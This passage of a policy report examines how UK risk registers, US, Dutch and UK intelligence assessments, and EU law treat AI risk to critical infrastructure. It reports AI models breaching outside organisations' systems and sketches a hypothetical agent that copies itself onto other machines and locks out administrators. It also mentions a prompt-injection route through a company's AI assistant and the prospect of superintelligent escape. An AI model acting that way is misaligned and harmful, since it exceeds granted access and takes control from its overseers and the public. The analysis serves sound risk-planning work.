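The government justifies leaving AI among the chronic risks partly by pointing to uncertainty. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, noted that experts have identified theoretical pathways to loss of control but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain. Scoring the risk might make a guess look as reliable as an estimate based on a century of flood records.

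Separate entries for AI could also count the same risk twice. If criminals use AI to attack a water company, that is a cyberattack on water, which already has an entry. A second entry for "AI attack on water" would add nothing, and adding the two together would overstate the risk. The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share. For example, people without drinking water need tankers and bottled water whatever caused the failure.

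Politicians who want more have mostly asked for measures other than a score, such as formal recognition of AI as a national security threat. Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords, is leading a push for this recognition with the campaign group ControlAI, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026). One supporter, who was particularly concerned about superintelligent AI, wrote in PoliticsHome that more than 125 parliamentarians had joined the coalition, which also wants binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Ministers could grant the recognition in a speech without estimating the risk. Mohamed's question went further, because a risk in the register would normally have a department in charge, an expert panel and a worst-case scenario to plan for.

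The argument from uncertainty is weaker than it looks. The 2026 edition includes scored entries for a pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified and for a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. Officials can also publish how unsure they are. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the digital outage has a likelihood from 1% to above 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The government published that range even though it covers nine of the 25 squares on the matrix.

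A chronic risk can also have acute versions. Climate change is chronic, but heatwaves and floods have their own scores, and terrorism and cyber threats appear in both the National Risk Register and the Chronic Risks Analysis. The Chronic Risks Analysis includes two acute counterparts for AI, both of which are attacks by people. There is no acute counterpart for an AI system that causes an emergency without anyone intending it.

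Incidents of this kind have already happened, though on a much smaller scale. OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached its production database. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude also got into other organisations' systems. These incidents had not come to light when Jarvis answered Mohamed in February. The register came out on 14 July, too early to take much account of them.

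A useful scenario would resemble these events. For example, an AI agent that a company uses to maintain software might get into a hosting provider's network, copy itself onto other machines and lock out the administrators, disrupting hospitals and banks for several days. Planners would have to work out who could order an American developer to cut off the model, whether the hosting provider could isolate the affected machines, and what would happen if the agent was running on hardware that the developer did not control. Unlike an AI-assisted attack on a water company, this scenario would not count the same risk twice, because measures such as water tankers would not help much and a different response would be needed.

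The case for scoring an extreme loss of control, in which a superintelligent system permanently escapes human authority, is much weaker. The method excludes highly unlikely extremes, and officials would first have to decide whether this is one, which experts disagree about. Even if they included it, emergency services could do little once it had happened. Preventing it through regulation and research would be more useful, and a register for emergency planners is a poor place to organise that work. The government is probably right to leave this possibility unscored, but it should consider a runaway software agent separately.

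Under the current rules, officials would presumably assess an AI accident over five years, because no malicious person would be behind it. They assess malicious threats over two years because those threats change quickly. AI also changes quickly, so a two-year likelihood for AI accidents would be easier to defend, and officials could check it sooner.

The government has since moved towards the kind of planning that a scenario would support. On 12 October it announced that it would prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It is also looking at how organisations could identify and report such incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

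In the same announcement, Narayan called it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like the recent breach of Australian health systems. Officials had given the new cyberattack entries a 5–25% chance over two years. The two judgements may be compatible, because Narayan gave no period and the scenarios differ. But the government has not published anything that explains which judgement a hospital or water company should rely on when deciding how much to spend on its defences.

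## Intelligence assessments of AI in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Britain's risk register gives no figure for how much AI raises the chance of a cyberattack. The closest public equivalent is a series of forecasts by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. American and Dutch agencies have also published assessments of AI. All three governments mainly produced threat assessments, but their analysts viewed AI very differently. Only the British analysts expressed their judgements about AI in words that readers can convert into numbers.

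### Who writes them, and for whom

Congress requires the American assessment every year. The National Intelligence Council prepared the latest one with all the intelligence agencies, using information available up to 14 March 2026. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) focused on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year, and offered policymakers more detail in classified briefings. The document has more than 30 pages, about one of which covers AI.

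In December 2024, the Dutch general intelligence service (AIVD), military intelligence service (MIVD) and national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) published a report devoted to AI, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"). It is written for a broad public, with a long introduction to how AI works and more than 120 numbered references.

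The British forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. It updated NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the two years from January 2024. The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, and writes for businesses of every size as well as security professionals. The minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 forecast at a conference and described it as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor.

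Readers can follow the references in the Dutch assessments and decide whether they support the conclusions. The American and British judgements presumably draw on better information, but readers have to take them largely on trust, so checking later whether the forecasts came true is especially useful.

### How the agencies picture AI

The American agencies treat AI mainly as a contest with China. They call China the most capable competitor in AI and say it aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030, helped by its large talent pool, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. They regard the American lead as a "first-mover advantage" and treat the ability to design and make advanced chips at home as an economic and geopolitical priority.

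The agencies also report that AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, which they consider a significant shift in modern warfare. AI could help design weapons, support cyber operations by attackers and defenders, and give uncrewed vehicles more autonomy. The agencies want humans to keep control of AI, and say that engineers must reduce the risks of its autonomy before anyone widely uses it in these ways. This advice is sensible but oddly placed, because it applies at least as much to American systems as to anyone else's, while most of the assessment is about what others might do to the United States. The agencies do not say which systems worry them, how control might fail or how likely that is. AI is also missing from their list of top concerns for the American homeland, which includes organised crime, migration, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

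The Dutch agencies judged that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. They attributed the threat to how people use AI and what they intend, not to the technology itself. For example, ChatGPT can be used to summarise a long report or to write phishing emails. The agencies considered AI's possible effects on each of the six national security interests that Dutch officials already use to assess risks.

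| Interest | What it covers | The agencies' judgement in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial security | Dutch and allied territory, and digital space | AI already strengthens military and cyber threats |
| Physical security | Lives, health and basic necessities | No substantial threat yet |
| Economic security | A working economy, including essential services | Dependence on foreign companies and states could become dangerous |
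| Ecological security | The natural environment | No malicious use so far, and energy and water use are hard to measure |
| Social and political stability | Daily life and the democratic rule of law | Disinformation, propaganda and discriminatory decisions can be a threat |
| International legal order and stability | Treaties, norms and institutions | The race for AI leadership affects the international order |

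The six interests are broad enough to cover dangers that a list of hostile states would leave out. In 2025 the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank on international affairs, also applied them to its scenarios for AI.

Analysts' views of AI and economic security depend heavily on their country. The success of American technology companies is a national asset for the United States, while the Netherlands increasingly depends on those companies, and on Chinese ones, as suppliers. The Dutch agencies worried that such companies, or the states behind them, could put pressure on the government if it did not give them what they wanted. They cited the conflict between the social media platform X and Brazil's Supreme Court as an example of a company challenging a state over democratic freedoms. In the most extreme case, they wrote, a foreign government might sabotage essential services through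 the AI software those services use.

The NCSC assessed a much narrower subject, the use of AI to break into computer systems. It expected AI to help intruders research victims, find flaws in software, trick staff, write basic malware and sort through stolen data. It expected the most important development to be in finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. It also warned that AI systems give intruders another way in. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a document that a company's AI assistant reads, and may then reach any other company systems the assistant has access to.

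### Is AI a danger in itself?

The Dutch agencies' answer has merit. It discourages panic and directs attention to people with bad intentions, whom intelligence services know how to investigate. It also allows for the benefits of AI, including its use in defending against cyberattacks.

But the agencies also warned of dangers that involve no bad intentions. Careless use of AI, they said, could harm national security by accident, with consequences ranging from discriminatory decisions to the failure of essential services. They also described people's inability to understand how large models reach their decisions as a serious and possibly dangerous shortcoming. No one with bad intentions ordered the AI break-ins of summer 2026 either. Even if the developers caused these incidents rather than the technology, governments would still have reason to include AI in their planning, just as they include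 dams that could fail through poor maintenance.

The agencies considered the possibility that AI could escape human control. They wrote that no system of the time could survive, copy and adapt itself independently, but noted recent research in which new models carried out relevant tasks. They rated the chance that loss of control would affect national security "at some point" as very small. Because this estimate has no end date, it is harder to defend than one for 2025 alone and requires a view about decades of progress in AI. In their introduction, the agencies went further and wrote that AI will certainly not mean the end of humanity, but their discussion of loss of control does not justify that certainty.

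Much of this reflects when it was written. In 2024 the agencies cited tests by RAND, an American research organisation, which concluded that the models of the time could not help people make biological weapons. They also wrote that AI's influence on cyberattacks was not clearly visible. Neither statement can be relied on for the models of December 2026.

### Turning words into probabilities

In 1951 American analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Intelligence agencies have since tried to avoid such differences in interpretation by giving certain terms for probability fixed meanings. British analysts, including those at the NCSC, use a scale called the probability yardstick.

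| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probably | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Some of these terms mean higher probabilities than an ordinary reader would expect. A "realistic possibility" means close to even odds. In 2025 the NCSC used the phrase for the prospect that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve fast enough. It called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, a term that allows a chance of up to about one in three. The yardstick is also inconsistent with the risk register, which gives its highest likelihood score to anything above 25%. The NCSC would call an event with a 30% chance "unlikely", while the Cabinet Office would score it 5 out of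 5.

A precise probability is also not much use if the event is vague. Five of the NCSC's six key judgements in 2025 contain "almost certainly", but several could hardly turn out to be wrong. One is that AI will continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective, and another is that insufficient security will give attackers more opportunity, which is nearly true by definition. The judgement about fully automated attacks is much more useful because it could turn out to be wrong.

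The Dutch agencies use similar words less strictly. In their introduction they write that AI will "probably" strengthen nearly all existing threats, and in their conclusion that it "very likely" strengthens various existing threats. Both could be right, because the second claim covers fewer threats, but the main text does not tie either term to a percentage. American analysts have a scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80%, a slightly wider range than in Britain. They use "probably" and "almost certainly" when they write about smuggling routes, missiles and foreign hackers, and they forecast that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Their page on AI contains none of these words and no such figures.

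The probability terms in an assessment can change when others report it. In June 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told a London audience that attackers were "highly likely" by 2028 to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology in critical infrastructure. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quoted the phrase in full. RUSI, the defence think tank that hosted the speech, summarised the judgement as "likely" in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). On the yardstick, "highly likely" means a probability of 80–90%, while "likely" means 55–75%.

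In November, the NCSC judged that a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to hit critical infrastructure by 2028. Reports of this judgment again differed in certainty. In its *NCSC Annual Review*, the industry body techUK wrote that such malware would "likely" be used. The Straits Times ran a Reuters story under a much firmer headline, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. A board that read only one of these could easily misjudge the likelihood.

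### How the forecasts held up in 2026

The NCSC has updated its forecast. Horne's June speech drew on a new assessment, and on 3 November the agency published its annual review and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. The review covers September 2025 to August 2026, so it offers a first chance to check the May 2025 predictions.

The prediction that has held up best is that AI would improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the NCSC found that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. Most successful intrusions still exploited familiar weaknesses. The NCSC is assessing its own prediction here, and it can only count attacks that somebody noticed. But the finding fits the Monterrey break-in, as does the NCSC's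 prediction that AI tools would highly likely spread intrusion skills to a wider range of attackers.

It is harder to tell whether attacks have become more frequent and intense, which the NCSC had considered almost certain. The agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks during the review year, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK. That is about one and a half serious incidents a week, but earlier in 2026 Horne had spoken of four, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). Either the two figures measure different things or serious incidents became much rarer, contrary to what the forecast implied. In any case, a total cannot show how many attacks would have happened without AI. To test its prediction, the NCSC would have to record whether AI played a part in each incident and explain how it determined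 this.

The NCSC's prediction about fully automated attacks now looks the most doubtful. The agency expected skilled people to stay involved, and a person was in charge in Monterrey, but no attacker directed the AI models that broke into outside systems during the summer. Those intrusions arguably fall outside the prediction, because nobody planned them as attacks or because they were not advanced enough. The prediction also has a year left to run. Still, the capability has advanced quickly. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions research in which AI agents made rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. In December the NCSC titled a blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which suggests that it had not fully expected this progress.

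As the NCSC feared, the threat has grown faster than Britain's defences. This is the central message of the 2026 review, according to techUK. Horne blamed years of "tech on the cheap" and said the best recent example was a group of flaws known as PHP2Shell. The NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about these flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

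The new forecasts will be hard to check. Judging the malware forecast will require a definition of AI-powered malware by 2028. A program that consults an AI model while running clearly qualifies, but a criminal may also have written ordinary ransomware with help from a chatbot, which leaves no trace in the finished program. If such programs count, the forecast may already have come true without anyone being able to prove it. Reports of the other new forecast already differ. techUK wrote that by 2028 states will be able to use AI in their cyber operations, while Infosecurity Magazine wrote that states including Russia and China will do so routinely.

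### What is missing

The American assessment has the biggest omissions. Its page on AI does not mention disinformation, which the Dutch agencies discussed at length in 2024. They described a Russian influence campaign, which they helped disrupt, that used AI to create fake profiles on X. They also described a telephone message in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice, probably cloned, urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote.

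The American chapter on cyber threats does not mention AI either, even though the Mexican intrusions took place just across the border and ended before the assessment's cut-off date. It covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs in some detail, and reports that China and Russia are still preparing positions inside networks for later attacks. The assessment's closest reference to attackers using AI is a remark in the technology chapter that AI could influence cyber operations. The summary that water utilities received therefore included a warning about Chinese hackers but no official view on whether AI had made those hackers more dangerous.

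The agencies probably knew more than they published in March. On 22 June, the United States joined Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in stating that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) notes that the agencies had already observed AI making intrusions more efficient. Models improved quickly that spring, so new information may explain part of the difference. But the March document was also short, so the agencies had to choose what to include, and they used its page on AI mainly for economic and military competition.

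The NCSC's forecast is narrower than the American assessment because it leaves out influence operations. The agency says so at the start, so the omission does not imply that AI-generated propaganda is harmless. The Dutch agencies also acknowledged a limit, explaining in an annex that they had used the six interests to describe how AI could threaten national security and had not determined how large the threat is.

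### Why a threat assessment cannot replace a risk assessment

That annex comes close to defining the problem. The Dutch risk method breaks the six interests into 18 kinds of harm, including deaths, costs and disruption to daily life, which officials use to judge how badly an event would hurt the country. The intelligence agencies used the method's headings but did not judge how severe the harm would be. A minister reading their analysis would learn that AI could worsen both sabotage and extremist propaganda, but not which deserved more money.

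Treating a threat judgement as a risk estimate can mislead. In June 2026 the NCSC judged it highly likely (80–90%) that attackers would use AI against old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028. A month later, the UK's National Risk Register gave its new cyberattack scenarios a 5–25% chance over two years. Both can be right because the register's scenarios require an attack to succeed and do serious damage. The NCSC's prediction would come true if a single attacker used an AI tool against an outdated server at a power company, even if nothing broke.

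The NCSC's number is even less informative for a single operator. Suppose a country has 1,000 operators of critical infrastructure, and there is an 85% chance that an AI-assisted ransomware attack will hit one of them, chosen at random. Each operator's own chance is then below 0.1%. Attackers do not choose at random, so a badly defended utility should expect a higher risk than a well-defended one, but it would have to examine its own systems to find out how much higher. It would also need to know what the attack might do, because a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure could lock the payroll computers for a day or stop water treatment for a month.

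Horne now argues that cyber security should be treated as a contest rather than a risk to be managed. In his June speech he said that the only benchmark that matters is how an organisation compares with its opponent, and that executives will never be done investing. He has a point, because attackers adapt and a company that only matches its industry's average may still be an easy target. But telling a hospital that it will never be done investing doesn't help it choose between a better firewall and a backup generator. The benchmark also doesn't cover failures such as a faulty update, where there is no opponent.

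Intelligence agencies can nevertheless give risk assessors information they could not get elsewhere. Horne said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May, and believed states were behind about 75% of them. Some intruders were quietly securing access that they could use to cause mass disruption during a war. Because these intruders have not yet done any damage, statistics about past losses would not reflect the danger.

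The register is the sensible place to combine this knowledge with estimates of vulnerability and harm, since departments already have to submit evidence of how AI affects the risks they score. If the government published even a paragraph on how the NCSC's June judgement had affected the July scores, a water company could see how much of the threat officials expected existing defences to stop.

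## AI and critical infrastructure in European Union law

The EU deals with AI risk mainly through legal duties attached to particular uses of AI. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, makes companies tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake, and leaves most other AI alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that companies use to build many products. Two directives from 2022 protect infrastructure whether or not it uses AI. As of December 2026, the rules for general-purpose models apply, but the AI Act's requirements for AI in infrastructure do not.

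### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Its infrastructure entry covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not cover a utility's billing chatbot, which is not a safety component. AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices can also be high-risk, under a different annex.

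Lawmakers rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026 because they thought the old one could cover too many systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only efficiency, convenience or similar ends does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

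Suppose a water company has two AI tools. One monitors pressure in the mains and closes a valve before a pipe bursts, so it is a safety component by design. The other runs the pumps at night, when electricity is cheap. It is also a safety component if a mistake could leave a hospital without water, even though its vendor would call its function optimisation. The vendor is the first to judge whether the tool qualifies, and it may not know that the pumps supply a hospital.

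Even for a listed use, a vendor can conclude that its system poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see them. The Omnibus reduced the information about this decision that the vendor must enter in the EU's database. The Act's original recitals also exclude components that serve only cybersecurity, so AI that looks for intruders in a power grid's control network is not high-risk under this entry.

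### What vendors and operators must do

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A provider of a high-risk system must identify, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life. It must also use suitable data, write technical documentation, make sure people can oversee the system, and test its accuracy and security. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs.

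Each provider will have to judge both the likelihood and the severity of harm, which none of the 17 American sector assessments did, but only for one product and in documents meant for regulators. Providers of infrastructure AI also check their own compliance, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III for which the Act provides outside assessors. If ten grid operators bought the same tool, its provider's documents could be in order even if no one had considered what would happen if all ten lost it on the same day.

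Many systems will never be subject to these duties. The Act will cover a system sold before the requirements take effect only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's recitals, a vendor that has sold a single unit by then can keep selling identical ones without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private utility could install a control system in 2027 and run it for decades without the Act's requirements ever applying to it.

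### When a general-purpose model poses systemic risk

The rules for general-purpose models depend on the model itself, regardless of how customers use it. Foo (2025) reported in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, reserves the term systemic risk for very advanced models that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

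The computing-power threshold is easy to check, and developers can tell before training whether a model will cross it. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. For example, it does not show whether a model can find flaws in a water company's control software. The Act therefore also requires developers of these models to evaluate them, test them by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

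The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Following it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and many products they build on their own models, but the Omnibus leaves supervision of AI in critical infrastructure to national authorities.

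### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
| Requirements for Annex III uses, including infrastructure | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
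| Requirements for high-risk products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not the reporting duty, which applies only to providers of high-risk systems. Until December 2027, a vendor whose AI tool causes a blackout can therefore reasonably argue that its product is not yet classified as high-risk and that it does not have to report.

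Lawmakers explained the delay by saying that the technical standards and the national authorities were both behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Omnibus became law, lists only five countries, including Ireland and Italy, that had fully notified the Commission of their contact points. National authorities have had enforcement powers since August, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can start only where a country has set up its authority.

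In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not fix. Someone who thinks the demands are reasonable could be just as dissatisfied, because the delay gives vendors sixteen more months to sell infrastructure AI that the Act may never cover. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another postponement, since the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. However, the original dates were also fixed, and lawmakers changed them in about nine months.

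### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident under the Act is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

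Under the EU AI Act, a disruption counts as an infrastructure incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. A disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives or basic supplies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of irreversible disruption such as contaminated water, medical records that nobody can reconstruct, and a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that darkened half a country for two days but left the equipment intact would therefore not count. Neither would an AI-caused repeat of the July 2024 IT outage, as long as the computers could be repaired. Either event might still count as another kind of incident if someone died, but near misses do not count under any category.

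After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. The provider then reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which reproduces the law as amended, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if infrastructure is disrupted. The first report may be incomplete.

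The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports, so the public may never learn how many there are.

The Commission was due to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. It opened a consultation on the draft that September and had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable.

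A separate procedure already applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives specific deadlines, which match those in the Code of Practice. Developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

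The five-day category matters because the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The definition was also written for AI systems, as the Commission acknowledges in its draft, while this procedure concerns models. Lawyers and consultants already disagree about the consequences. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act had required a report that OpenAI filed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the Act did cover the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but that it might not cover future incidents. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers but copies nothing of value, it may be hard to identify any of the four harms, though regulators would still want to know about the breach.

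### One blackout under three laws

The two directives of 2022 apply to infrastructure operators. The NIS2 Directive requires important organisations in sectors such as energy, water and transport to manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. The German Marshall Fund's *Cybersecurity Explainer* describes it as part of a shift towards treating cybersecurity as a risk to the whole economy. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) covers physical and other dangers, including storms, accidents and sabotage. It required each government to assess the risks to its essential services by January 2026 and at least every four years after that. Governments then identify critical entities, which must assess their own risks.

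These national assessments are the natural place for an EU government to estimate how likely an AI failure is to cut off power or water. The directive does not require a separate estimate for AI, and governments do not have to publish the assessment results.

Suppose that in January 2029 a power company uses an AI tool, bought in 2028, to decide which districts to disconnect when electricity runs short. A faulty sensor gives the tool wrong readings, and it cuts power to a city of 200,000 people for nine hours. Nobody attacked the company and its equipment is undamaged, but a patient at home dies when their breathing machine stops.

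| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CER | Power company | National authority for critical entities | 24 hours |
| NIS2 | Power company | National cyber incident team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| AI Act | Vendor of the tool | Market surveillance authority | Ten days, because of the death |

NIS2 applies even without an attacker, because it covers any event that compromises the availability of services provided through computer systems. Under the AI Act, the tool is a safety component because its failure endangers people. The blackout counts as a serious incident only because it caused a death, since the disruption itself was reversible. If the tool had instead overloaded a substation that took three years to replace, the vendor would have had two days to report it.

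But the vendor may not have to report the blackout or the death to the market surveillance authority. Where a provider of an Annex III system is already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, Article 73 limits its reports to breaches of fundamental rights. In its draft, the Commission applied this exception to all the infrastructure sectors in Annex III, on the grounds that NIS2 and CER already cover them. The law firm Latham & Watkins read the draft the same way. Under this exception, the vendor would still have to report the tool if it had systematically cut off poorer districts, which is one of the draft's own examples.

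The Commission's reading is hard to reconcile with the law. The exception applies only if the provider has equivalent duties, but here the power company has them, and the vendor may be a software firm that NIS2 does not cover. The reading also appears to conflict with an earlier passage of the same draft, which treats an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act if AI caused it. The Act exempts deployers of infrastructure AI from the fundamental rights assessment that it requires of many other public-service deployers. Under the Commission's reading, only a fundamental rights violation would still trigger a report, and the power company never had to assess that risk.

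There is a good argument for avoiding duplicate reports, since engineers restoring power should not have to fill in three forms and the energy regulator needs the information more urgently than the AI regulator does. But the Commission wrote that the AI Act's reports should provide early warning of harmful patterns. If the same tool failed in Austria, Portugal and Finland, each country's cyber authority could see one unexplained blackout, while the AI authorities would not learn of any of them. Having the cyber authority pass on any report that mentions AI would fix most of this without giving the power company more work.

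The vendor may have another duty, to report the incident, if an attacker tampered with its software. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected devices and software to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026) notes that these rules have their own triggers and reporting channels. A faulty sensor alone would not require a report under the Act.

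If a blackout happened in December 2026, the AI Act would add no reporting duty for the AI vendor. The power company would report under national laws implementing NIS2 and CER, but only in countries that had passed those laws.

### The exclusion for national security and defence

The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. EU member states have primary responsibility for their own security and did not want to hand it over through a product safety law. If a system also has a civilian use, the Act covers that use. For example, if an army's drone-detection software were used to guard a civilian airport, the Act could apply to the airport's version.

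The AI Act's national security exclusion limits what authorities can learn about AI failures in infrastructure. If an intelligence service used an AI tool to protect the power grid and the tool disconnected a substation by mistake, the Act would not require the tool's maker to report the error. Even if the service investigated thoroughly, a utility using a similar commercial tool would have no right to the findings.

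In *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Cheverton (2025) argues that the boundaries of exclusions for military AI in civil regulation are "porous" because the same technology serves civilian and military users. Civil rules could change which tools companies offer to armed forces. Courts interpreting those rules could affect what armed forces may do, particularly outside combat. Compliance could also make military AI more expensive or riskier to develop.

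The argument is most convincing for general-purpose models. A defence ministry that builds a planning tool on a commercial model is exempt from the Act, but the model's developer is not. If the developer delays a release in Europe or limits what the model can do to comply, the ministry gets a later or weaker model. The effect on courts is more speculative, and the paper describes most of these effects as possibilities. The AI company PrimerAI sponsored the paper, which came out before the duties for general-purpose models applied.

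Some spread of civilian standards into defence would be welcome. Cheverton recommends that defence organisations align their technical standards with civilian ones and adopt civilian risk-assessment tools, partly to save money. A common method would also make it easier to compare failures of military and civilian systems, if armed forces were willing to share the results.

### How Ireland assessed AI in its public bodies

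Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) published its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* in 2026 for public bodies that use AI. The assessment followed an earlier national one that had identified AI as a systemic risk. The agency reviewed published research, designed the assessment, surveyed public bodies and interviewed some of their staff before drafting its findings. It also used real attacks on AI systems to write scenarios for each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement.

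The agency's survey found that AI use was at an early stage but accelerating. Most of the organisations that responded had some policies and basic security controls, but few monitored their AI systems specifically, and many struggled to find staff with the right skills. They worried more about data quality and data protection than about technical infrastructure. In half the organisations, only some staff had access to cloud-based language models. The agency warned that this could encourage the rest to use tools without permission, and respondents were already worried about ungoverned use. Many also expected to consider AI agents soon. The agency singled out agents because they often have high-level access and can act on a large scale.

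The survey gives the Irish agency evidence from the organisations themselves about how prepared they are, which the American and British documents mostly lack. It also covers risks other than hostile attacks, such as an AI system misinterpreting data and an essential service being withdrawn at a critical time. But respondents described their own security, and organisations tend not to know about weaknesses they have never looked for. The agency also supports wider use of AI in government, so it has reason to present the risks as manageable. It limited the assessment to cybersecurity and told public bodies to treat it as a baseline for their own.

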